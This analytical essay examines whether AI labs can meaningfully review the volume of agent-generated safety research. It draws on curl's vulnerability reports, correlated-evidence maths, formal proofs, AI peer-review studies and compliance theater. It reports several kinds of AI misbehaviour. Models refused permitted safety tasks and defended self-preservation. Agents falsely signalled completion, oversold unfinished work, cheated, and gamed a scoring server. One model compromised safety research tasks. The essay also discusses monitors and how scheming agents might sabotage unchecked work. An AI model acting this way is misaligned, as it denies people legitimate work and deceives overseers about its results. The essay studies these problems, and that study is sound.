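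In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that each report took hours to days to assess, and that better reports took longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw was usually quick. Later that month, he wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), that the team was receiving about ten new reports a day. Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

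In November, curl received 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic's automated scanner. The email included code to reproduce each problem and, in many cases, a proposed fix (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Nine days later, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, November 14, 2026).

The scanner's reports therefore did well on reproduction, since most of the defects were real, but poorly on interpretation, since they were wrong about what the defects meant for security. Stenberg's slides similarly describe AI-written reports in general as technically accurate but weak on security context. Interpretation is also relatively easy in security, because experts can often show whether an attacker could exploit a defect. Alignment researchers rarely have such a direct test.

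Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (June 5, 2026) that security reports had also taken time from other work on curl, and he apologized for merging fewer changes than planned. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October, it began handling less serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

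The curl team fixed real vulnerabilities that attackers might otherwise have found. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues against ignoring AI-written reports, because most are accurate and ignoring them would make curl's users less safe. The case is good evidence that useful output can overwhelm the people who check it, but it doesn't prove that curl would be better off with fewer reports.

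Other institutions have also started to ration what they accept. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the largest site for sharing unpublished papers now limits submissions to two a month. In December, *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) described a journal that turned down a paper unread because the journal had too few reviewers. A lab with a mandatory safety share has less freedom to reduce its output, because it has to spend the compute on something. It could produce fewer results by running experiments that use more compute, or leave results unread.

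### How much many studies are worth together

Even if a lab checked every result perfectly, it would still have to combine the results into a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unsound. An assessment that treated the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence would therefore be overconfident, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper were correct.

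A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has variance s² (a measure of its uncertainty), and that the errors of any two studies have correlation r. The average of all n estimates has variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent studies, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. The n correlated studies are therefore worth only

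n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten studies are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6.

| Correlation between studies | Ten studies are worth | A hundred are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging more studies cancels the errors peculiar to each one but leaves the errors they share. If the correlation between the studies' errors is r, any number of studies is equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five, so a lab that increases its output from 200 studies to 1,250 only goes from the equivalent of 4.90 independent studies to 4.98. The limit remains even if reviewers check every study perfectly, because a study can be accurate about its own experiment and still share a mistaken assumption with the rest.

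Ignoring the correlation can make a model look far safer than it is. Suppose a lab starts with a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and each study's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent studies would multiply the odds in the model's favor by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the studies have a correlation of 0.2 and normally distributed errors, they multiply the odds by only about 12, which leaves a chance of about 8%. Even an unlimited number of such studies couldn't reduce that chance below 3%.

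Human researchers face the same problem because they share theories, methods and biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents, since copies of one model also share their training and weights. Reviewers add more correlation when they all find the same kind of argument persuasive. The NeurIPS experiments can't detect a shared bias like this, because two committees with the same mistaken taste would agree with each other. Adding reviewers can reduce the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias they all have.

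The formula is greatly simplified and applies to studies of a single question, such as whether a particular model is scheming. Ten studies of ten different failures might be valuable because they cover more ground, and a study that produces a better training method is valuable in itself. A single decisive experiment could also outweigh hundreds of weak ones. The ceiling therefore applies to the evidence behind a specific safety judgment, and a lab may have good reasons to continue research after that evidence stops improving.

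A bigger practical difficulty is that nobody knows r. Researchers can see that two studies use the same technique, but they may miss a deeper assumption that both share. Bowkis and colleagues also note that the errors in a group of studies can be dependent even when no two studies' errors correlate. For example, the errors in studies A and B might be independent, while study C is wrong when exactly one of them is wrong and right otherwise. If A and B are each wrong half the time, C's errors don't correlate with those of either one, but anyone who knew whether A and B were right would also know whether C was.

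The correlation can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't gradient hack, meaning deliberately interfere with its own training. If the next model learns to do it, all of those studies become unreliable at once. Engineers who assess safety-critical systems sometimes draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that shows which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions. This helps only with dependencies that somebody has already identified.

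A lab could make the evidence easier to combine by relying on a few key studies. But if an agent chose them, the assessment would depend on the agent's judgment about which studies mattered. AI reviewers, debates between AI models and research summaries might help people evaluate the evidence, but they wouldn't automatically make the studies more independent.

Lowering the correlation would help far more than adding studies of the same kind. Ten studies with a correlation of 0.1 provide more independent evidence than any number with a correlation of 0.2. Suppose a lab with 200 studies correlated at 0.2 develops a completely separate method and uses it for 20 studies, also correlated with each other at 0.2. Those 20 would add the equivalent of about 4.2 independent studies, roughly fifty times as much as another 1,050 studies of the old kind. Full separation is unrealistic when the same lab,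 staff and agents do all the work. Even a partly independent method could add more than a thousand repetitions of the old one, but developing it would take judging hours.

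## Whether AI reviewers and machine-checked results raise the limit

The case for a ceiling on useful safety research assumes that agents can't replace the hours people spend judging research. The strongest counterexample comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days. One researcher steered the work with occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

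The proof is 13 million lines of code long. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 13,000 hours, or more than six working years, to read it. Even at eight hours a day, the researcher would have spent only 88 hours on the project, or about 11 seconds for each of the proof's 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### What a proof checker leaves for people

The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A reviewer who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. Human checking is much slower. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of the theorem in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles then spent a year repairing it.

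People still have to make sure that the agents proved the right thing. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add new axioms. Software can easily detect both, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It is harder to check that the formal statement means what people intended. Errors that make the statement easier to prove are more dangerous than errors that make it false, because no proof of a false statement would pass. If somebody had typed "n = 4" instead of "n is greater than 2", the kernel would have accepted Fermat's own, far shorter proof of that case. Anthropic guarded against this with a program that compared the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

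Other statements take more work to check. In October, the company Axiom Math completed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. To be sure of the final statement, a reader must confirm the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. This requires a specialist, but only a tiny fraction of the work of checking the proof.

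*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked eight hours a day throughout the project, they would have had about 6,000 hours in total, but reading the code at 1,000 lines an hour would take 43,100 hours. The machine check was also stricter than decades of human review. Most of the problems it exposed in the published arguments were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

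A separate project at Tsinghua University had formalized four major theorems from the same classification by August. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) lists telling whether the code is faithful to the original papers as one of the project's four main technical challenges. When the system reaches a doubtful passage, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

Supervision has also become less necessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Fermat run, where 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The new proof was one seventh as long as the first. People had supplied the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. The remaining human contribution was therefore mostly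 specification, some of which earlier agents had produced.

### Theorems about AI systems

A safety lab could use formal proof on some of its software. Agents might prove that a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) never sends data to the internet, or that a monitoring system catches an attack with at least a certain probability, given some assumptions about the attacker. What a theorem states matters even more here than in mathematics. Suppose agents prove that a monitor blocks every harmful action, where "harmful" means any action on a list. The proof checker would accept a correct proof, but the monitor could still let through harmful actions that nobody had thought to list.

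Formal proof probably covers only a small part of alignment research, because most findings in the field aren't theorems. The claim that a training method made a model more honest, for example, is about how a system with billions of parameters behaves, including on inputs nobody has tried. Proving it would first require a formal definition of honesty that captures what people mean by the word, and no such definition exists.

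Benchmarks save reviewers some of the same work, but a high score needs more human scrutiny than an accepted proof. Agents repeatedly gamed the scoring server in Anthropic's April experiment, whereas they can't get an invalid proof past the kernel with a clever guess.

### Ways to shorten a review

For research that software can't score, a lab could use AI models to reduce how much people have to read. In the simplest method, a second model reads an agent's report, code and logs and lists possible faults. A person then checks that list instead of the whole project.

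In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each tries to find the weakest step in the other's case. A person judges only the step on which the models finally disagree, which might be one paragraph of a hundred-page argument. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to attack. If a false claim rests on an assumption that both models share, neither will challenge it.

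A lab could also break a large question into smaller ones. A person may struggle to tell whether a model has become more honest, but can more easily check whether test questions leaked into the training data, or whether twenty answers marked "honest" contain any lies. Other models can answer some of these smaller questions. This saves a lot of time if the small answers settle the large question, but reviewers can miss a flaw in how the answers fit together even when each one is correct.

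Condensed summaries take the least effort but are perhaps the riskiest option. If an agent cuts a 40-page report to two pages, the reviewer reads 95% less but sees only what the agent chose to include. Someone who samples passages from the full report can check whether the summary is accurate, although serious omissions might be rare enough that a small sample misses them.

These methods may help least with hard fuzzy tasks, where labs need them most. Anthropic's scalable oversight research, which covers methods like these, made little progress on such tasks in 2025. Leike doesn't know why, but guesses that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, which would leave these methods with little to add. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that they could help an average online worker evaluate new research in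 string theory. A safety lab's reviewers know far more about their subject than that worker knows about string theory, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about much more capable agents than as a description of the present.

### How well AI reviewers find mistakes

Ordinary review by a model is the easiest of these methods to test, because researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant ones, such as percentages that added up to more than 100%. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the papers.

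Skepthical, a group of specialized agents that the same team built, did best on the astrophysics papers. A single GPT-5.5 model with long instructions did best on the machine learning papers. The two systems found the following shares of the planted errors.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74% | 91% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% |
| Misrepresented citations | 47% | 58% |
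| Other inconsistencies | 82% | 84% |
| All types | 71% | 81% |

How many errors AI reviewers find depends heavily on which model a lab uses and how it sets the model up. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. When Claude ran as an agent with access to tools, detailed instructions raised its score by 32 percentage points. It wrote 21 programs to check the papers' numbers with those instructions and none without them. Even with the instructions, it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical requires its agents to read the cited papers, and on astrophysics it caught far more citation errors than any other system.

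AI review could help a lab a great deal. In the earlier example of hurried review, 500 of the lab's 1,250 results were flawed, and so were 21% of those it accepted. Suppose an AI reviewer first removes 75% of the flawed results and rejects no sound ones. People then review 875 results instead of 1,250. If they hurry and catch 60% of the remaining flaws, the lab accepts 750 sound results and 50 flawed ones. Of the accepted results, 6% are flawed, the same share as if people had carefully reviewed only 200 results, but the lab has absorbed more than six times as many sound ones.

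That calculation assumes people can catch flaws the AI reviewer missed as easily as any others. If the remaining flaws are harder and people catch only 20% of them, the flawed share is 12%. Real flaws may also differ from planted ones. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors with a definite location and a right answer, and they didn't test whether the reviewers could spot missing controls or a mistaken interpretation. Interpretation is the slowest part of checking a safety result, so the test provides little evidence about the hours that are hardest to replace.

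Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing judgment in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 human- and AI-written criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

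This is strong evidence that AI has at least some ability to judge research. But the scientists also identified 16 weaknesses in the models that human reviewers didn't share. The models often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over several long files, or exaggerated minor problems. A safety lab should worry about the first two in particular, because alignment methods are new and agents leave very long logs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

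*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer agreed with human decisions on conference papers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. That is a modest standard, because the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about half of the papers that one of them had accepted.

### The time it takes to read an AI review

AI reviews save time only if checking them is quicker than doing the review oneself. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so checking a whole review took about 40 minutes. The earlier estimate for conferences was based on two hours per human review, about three times as long.

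The saving could disappear if the AI reviewer wrote too much. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tested AI reviews of 20 computer-architecture papers. The reviews included most of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, especially the severe ones, but also between 4 and 54 comments per paper that matched no human concern. At 9.5 minutes each, 54 extra comments would take more than eight hours to check. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting each AI review to five criticisms, though a reviewer with such a limit might leave out the most important one.

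The gain for a whole project also depends on how much of its judging time goes to verification. In the hypothetical lab from earlier, each project needs ten judging hours. If three of those go to specification, four to supervision and three to verification, an AI review that cuts verification to 40 minutes raises the lab's limit from 200 projects a week to about 261. If agents also needed no supervision, the limit would be 545. Even with no supervision or verification, the three hours of specification would limit the lab to 667 projects, just over half of the 1,250 it could run at a 25% safety share.

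Agents can also take over some of the specification. In Anthropic's August experiment, research directions from experienced people brought no measurable gain, although people still chose and checked the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

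### Who checks the reviewer

Somebody has to check an AI reviewer that makes mistakes, and if another AI model does this, somebody has to check that model too. Lean avoids this regress because its kernel is small and changes little, so experts can examine it thoroughly and then rely on it for every proof. Nobody can examine a language model that way, and labs replace their models every few months.

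Adding another layer of AI review doesn't help much yet. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether models can rate criticisms as the scientists did. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an F1 score of 50.5% (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect). GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%. Two AI reviewers of the same paper also overlapped in 21% of comparisons between their criticisms, while two people overlapped in only 3%, so a panel of models adds fewer new points of view than its size suggests. The study of planted errors also used AI judges to decide which errors each review had caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one of the 30 papers.

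The strongest argument against a fixed ceiling is probably that people can check a random sample of the results an AI reviewer has accepted. If reviewers carefully examine 300 of these results, chosen at random, and find no flaws, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the accepted results are flawed. At three hours each, the sample takes 900 hours whether the AI reviewer has accepted 1,000 results or 100,000, so the human effort no longer grows with the amount of research.

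Having people check a sample of results works much better for common mistakes than for rare ones. To show that fewer than one result in 10,000 had a flaw, they would need to check about 30,000 results and find no flaws, which would take 90,000 hours. A lab may need that level of confidence if a single bad result could lead it to trust a dangerous model. Sampling also works only if people can recognize a flaw when they look closely. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, they might examine a sample of 300 results, miss the same flaw every time and conclude that the AI reviewer was excellent.

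*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week as potentially harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged records, and people then read about 50. People can use those 50 to check how often the monitors raise false alarms, but they would have to read unflagged records to find what the monitors missed. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so a random sample of the rest would have to be very large to find much.

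A lab can instead test the reviewer by planting errors, as Zubeldia and colleagues did. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true success rate on errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Marking the test takes very little time because people already know the answers, and the lab can repeat the test whenever it changes models. But the test covers only the kinds of errors people have thought of.

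### Leike, Carlsmith and the institutional objection

Leike is the most optimistic about automating the rest of the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people can leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to a model, provided it is as good as they are at alignment research and they trust it more than themselves to do that research well. He expects people to be able to read and understand what such a model does, because alignment research is their own field. If agents have poor research taste, they can try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting ones several times.

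This plan would save many judging hours, and some of it is already happening. Leike reports that Claude now does most of the team's transcript reading. But an expert who can understand one agent's research still doesn't have time to read the work of thousands. Repeating an experiment shows that a result is real, but not what it means. A commenter on the essay adds that every long task requires small judgment calls throughout, such as how to organize the code and what to plot, so a lab can't gather them all in one place for review. Most of these calls probably matter little, but it may be hard to know in advance which ones are important.

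Carlsmith's position depends more on the type of research. He distinguishes tasks in which researchers just try to raise a number, normal science, in which they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, and conceptual research, in which they mostly have to think a question through without experiments or proofs to settle it. Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They have a much weaker record with conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the future. An experiment on whether a monitor catches sabotage is normal science, while an argument about whether a far more capable model would start to sabotage its overseers is largely conceptual.

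Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. A lab that can't tell whether an agent's argument is right might study how the agent behaves on problems with known answers, or look inside the model for signs of deception. If good behavior on those problems carries over to problems without known answers, people don't need to judge every output. Carlsmith thinks such studies could be extremely powerful as long as the agent isn't scheming. A scheming agent might do honest work on the problems people can check and sabotage the rest, or hold back good research it could have done.

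Carlsmith would start with the empirical work and use large numbers of agents to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This gives a large safety share a useful purpose even when people have little time to judge results, because better evaluation methods let them judge more work per hour. He also points out that people can watch automated research and intervene only when they see a problem, so the work doesn't have to wait for them. The plan requires the empirical work to come early enough, and he counts a lack of time and investment among the most serious ways it could fail.

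*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes an assumption behind the more ambitious forecasts, in which some researchers expect alignment research to speed up as models become more capable, with most of the work happening in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a lab's output could still be limited by how it organizes and approves research, even if it bought better agents every few months.

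The Fermat project provides evidence on both sides. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded because people then provided better organization through Prove2Me, a platform that mapped which statements were still unproved and let any agent pick one up. Three months later, agents running a newer model reproduced the proof without the platform, using a shared database, one agent in charge of assigning tasks, and many results from the first run. The more capable agents had apparently learned to do some of the organizing themselves. This suggests that at least some institutional barriers will fall as models improve. The project is weaker evidence about a different kind of barrier, deciding who may approve a safety claim and on what evidence, because mathematicians can leave most of that judgment to a proof-checking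 kernel.

### Where the limit lifts, moves and stays

AI review affects different types of research so differently that a single estimate for "safety research" would be misleading. David Demitri Africa names five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task: easy verification, a clear specification, fast feedback, plentiful training data and the number of fields the task combines. Formal proofs do well on most of these. Once experts have agreed on the statement of a theorem about software or a well-defined protocol, the time available for judging results is largely no longer a limit, and a lab could use as many agents as it had theorems worth proving.

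The limit rises for experiments with good tests. Agents can run the experiments, other agents can look for errors, and people can check a sample, but people have to build the tests and replace them as agents learn to exploit them. Africa expects AI to do nearly all work of this kind, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model or implementing a control protocol from a written specification. More agents will help until the lab runs out of trustworthy tests, so the lab should spend its judging hours on making more tests.

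AI reviewers and machine-checked results raise the limit least for conceptual questions and for the overall safety assessment. An AI reviewer can point out gaps in an argument and save people some reading, but no test settles whether the argument is right, and checking a random sample helps only if people can recognize the errors in it.

These differences could change what a lab studies. Suppose the hypothetical lab's 200 weekly projects include 20 formal, 120 experimental and 60 conceptual projects, each needing ten hours of judging. AI then cuts the judging time to half an hour for each formal project and four hours for each experimental one, but saves no time on the conceptual ones. The same 200 projects now take 1,090 hours instead of 2,000. If the lab uses the 910 saved hours for more experiments, it can absorb about 427 projects a week. Its total output more than doubles, but it still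 completes only 60 conceptual projects, whose share of the total falls from 30% to 14%.

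## What agents change about compliance theater

A lab that can judge 200 projects a week but has to pay for 1,250 will have about a thousand that nobody has time to read. The easiest way to meet its quota is to run the projects anyway, log the chip-hours and file the results, but that would be compliance theater because the lab would meet the requirement only on paper.

Compliance theater doesn't require lying. A lab could keep accurate records, spend its full safety share on respectable-looking experiments and learn almost nothing. Fraud, such as logging an ordinary training run as an alignment experiment, is a separate offense, although the distinction is harder to draw when research serves both safety and capability.

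Compliance theater has at least four causes:

- The lab can't find enough able people, so it gives the work to whoever is available.
- The people doing the work realize it is for show and stop trying.
- The rule counts inputs, such as money or chip-hours, so useless work satisfies it as well as useful work does.
- The company gains by complying as cheaply as possible.

Agents relieve the shortage of capable staff and replace low morale with other problems. They don't change the rule or the company's incentives, but they make plausible output far easier to produce.

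### The shortage of able staff

Before agents, a lab that had to multiply its safety spending within a year would have hired people who weren't ready, or invented projects to suit the people it had. Now it can start using agents the same day, and the August experiment by Chen and colleagues showed how good they are at problems that software can score.

Before agents, a regulator could easily see the gap if a lab had money for 100 safety researchers but employed only 40. Now the lab can spend the remaining money on agents, so a shortage of qualified people no longer shows up as unspent money.

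### Do agents hold back, refuse or oversell?

An employee who suspects that nobody will read a report has little reason to write it well. That suspicion doesn't discourage agents, but they might still sabotage safety research, refuse to do it, or write up poor work convincingly.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage their work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found refusals but no confirmed sabotage. The models had to help monitor or change an AI model, sometimes themselves. One task was to make the model less protective of its own survival, and another was to make it less prone to false whistleblowing. Each task included opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. An AI grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of them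 and found only false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks, while GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 rarely did. The models that refused sometimes argued that self-preservation can be legitimate, that a model shouldn't help train itself, or that such a broad change needed human approval. Refusals depended mainly on the goal of the research and were about as common when the research concerned a different model as when it concerned the model doing the work.

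A lab that only counted completion signals would have recorded some of these refusals as finished research. When the models worked without a user, they had a tool for signaling that a task was complete. The two models that often refused also often used this tool without attempting the task, though they sometimes started work after two or three automatic reminders.

The institute's own staff ran into the problem too. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the test scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts so that a model under evaluation would say it was in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused.

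Souly and colleagues chose the safety goals partly because earlier versions of the Claude models had reacted to them unusually, so the models would probably refuse ordinary safety projects less often. The sabotage result is also limited, because the models could usually tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked directly, and a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident nobody would catch it.

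A later result is more worrying. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the UK institute found Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, to be about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean an increase from 0.5% to 3.5% or from 10% to 70%.

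The newer evidence on refusals is more reassuring. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) studied whether models refuse research that might harm the welfare of other AI models, and rated how much a refusal would set back safety research in each setting. In the two settings where a refusal would set it back the most, four of the five models never refused, and the fifth, Kimi, refused less than 1% of the time. The stated purpose made a large difference in an experiment on distress. Claude refused 51% of the time when the user said the work was not for research, compared with 15% to 17% in the versions with lower refusal rates.

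These refusals depend on a task's subject and stated purpose, whereas a demoralized employee reacts to the task being pointless. Neither study suggests that an agent would object to running the thousandth variation of an experiment whose results nobody reads. Refusals could make compliance theater slightly worse, because they would obstruct some sensitive alignment experiments but not harmless filler.

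Overselling is closer to what a demoralized employee does. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and produced long lists of what they had done. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of a small research project without mentioning it. Greenblatt then set up software that let an agent stop only after printing a statement that the work was thorough and complete, and agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

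Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that software couldn't grade cleanly. On some of these, Greenblatt saw agents cheat well over half the time. In Anthropic's August experiment, software scored every attempt, and the monitor caught far less cheating. On conceptual and writing tasks, which are even harder to check, the models often seemed to Greenblatt to be barely trying.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for work that merely looked finished, and doesn't think they were sabotaging their tasks. If training is the cause, a lab can't solve the problem by giving agents more meaningful projects, as it might with people. Asking them directly works better. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. A lab could easily automate that question, but has no reason to if it only needs a report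 that looks finished.

A separate AI reviewer also helped, though it sometimes accepted the first agent's misleading write-up as accurate. Where the problems were worst, reviews and instructions tailored to the issue resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

Greenblatt expects overselling to hurt safety research more than capability research, because companies have commercial reasons to fix the sloppiness that customers notice. In April the difference was probably modest. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

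This is mostly one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt acknowledges using them in ways that make the problems more common. But a lab with a large quota and few reviewers would probably use agents in much the same way, on long tasks with little human contact.

### Unhappy staff as a check

Demoralized people can also object, resign or talk to reporters. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all of humanity, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

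Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

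The baseline was also a problem, because OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023. If its total had tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), that amount would have been 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. According to Tech Brew, an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Even with that share, OpenAI was still on schedule under the most generous reading of the pledge.

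Jan Leike, who co-led the team before moving to Anthropic, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or broadly human-level AI) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

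OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. OpenAI's safety research continued after the departures and grew quickly in 2026.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back vested shares if they criticized it publicly. Altman said OpenAI had never used that power and was changing the agreements.

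Insiders have kept adding to the public record since then. "The OpenAI Files", a report by two watchdog groups, drew on insider accounts (Fortune, 2025). In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a former employee named Campbell testified that the company had also dissolved its AGI Readiness Team in late 2024 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury found for OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Musk was seeking Altman's removal and other changes, so the verdict is weak evidence about the compute pledge.

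The staff's objections exposed the shortfall within ten months but didn't get the team its compute. When people resign in protest, the lab also loses their judging hours, so it may become even less able to absorb safety research.

Agents would weaken this check because fewer people would know what was going on. Suppose each member of a safety team has an independent 10% chance of speaking out in a given year. The chance that at least one person speaks out that year is 93% in a team of 25, about the size of Superalignment when it closed, but 41% in a team of five people with many agents. Agents could in principle report theater themselves, but developers have good reason to discourage them from making accusations, since many might be false.

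The OpenAI case also supports measuring a safety share in compute. The team lacked the compute, and an auditor with a clear definition and access to the company's records could have discovered that within months.

### Two labs with the same audit result

Suppose two labs each devote 25% of their compute to safety and run 1,250 agent projects a week. The first lab's researchers read 200 of the results carefully and change how they train the next model. At the second lab, software files all 1,250 reports in a folder that nobody opens. An auditor who checks chip-hours would pass both. The auditor could also inspect the code and find real experiments at both labs, perhaps the same ones.

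The EU's AI Act ran into a similar difficulty by using training compute as a sign of how capable a model is. Epoch AI explains that this worked reasonably well when lawmakers drafted the act, because pre-training (the first stage of training) took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Newer training methods have weakened that connection. The connection between compute and safety research has weakened too. When people had to design each experiment, a large number of chip-hours was rough evidence that somebody wanted to know the answer. It no longer is, because agents can now design the experiments.

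Convincing paperwork has also become cheap. If a research report takes a person 40 hours, it costs $6,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human participants. If it takes an agent ten hours at $4 an hour, it costs $40, excluding any experiments. A million dollars would buy about 167 reports by people or 25,000 by agents. Greenblatt's impression is that AI models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check.

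A company that must use a minimum amount of compute on safety research can't save money by doing less of it. If it only wants to appear to comply, it can save its researchers' time by leaving the results unread, or get some value from the compute by passing off capability research as safety research.

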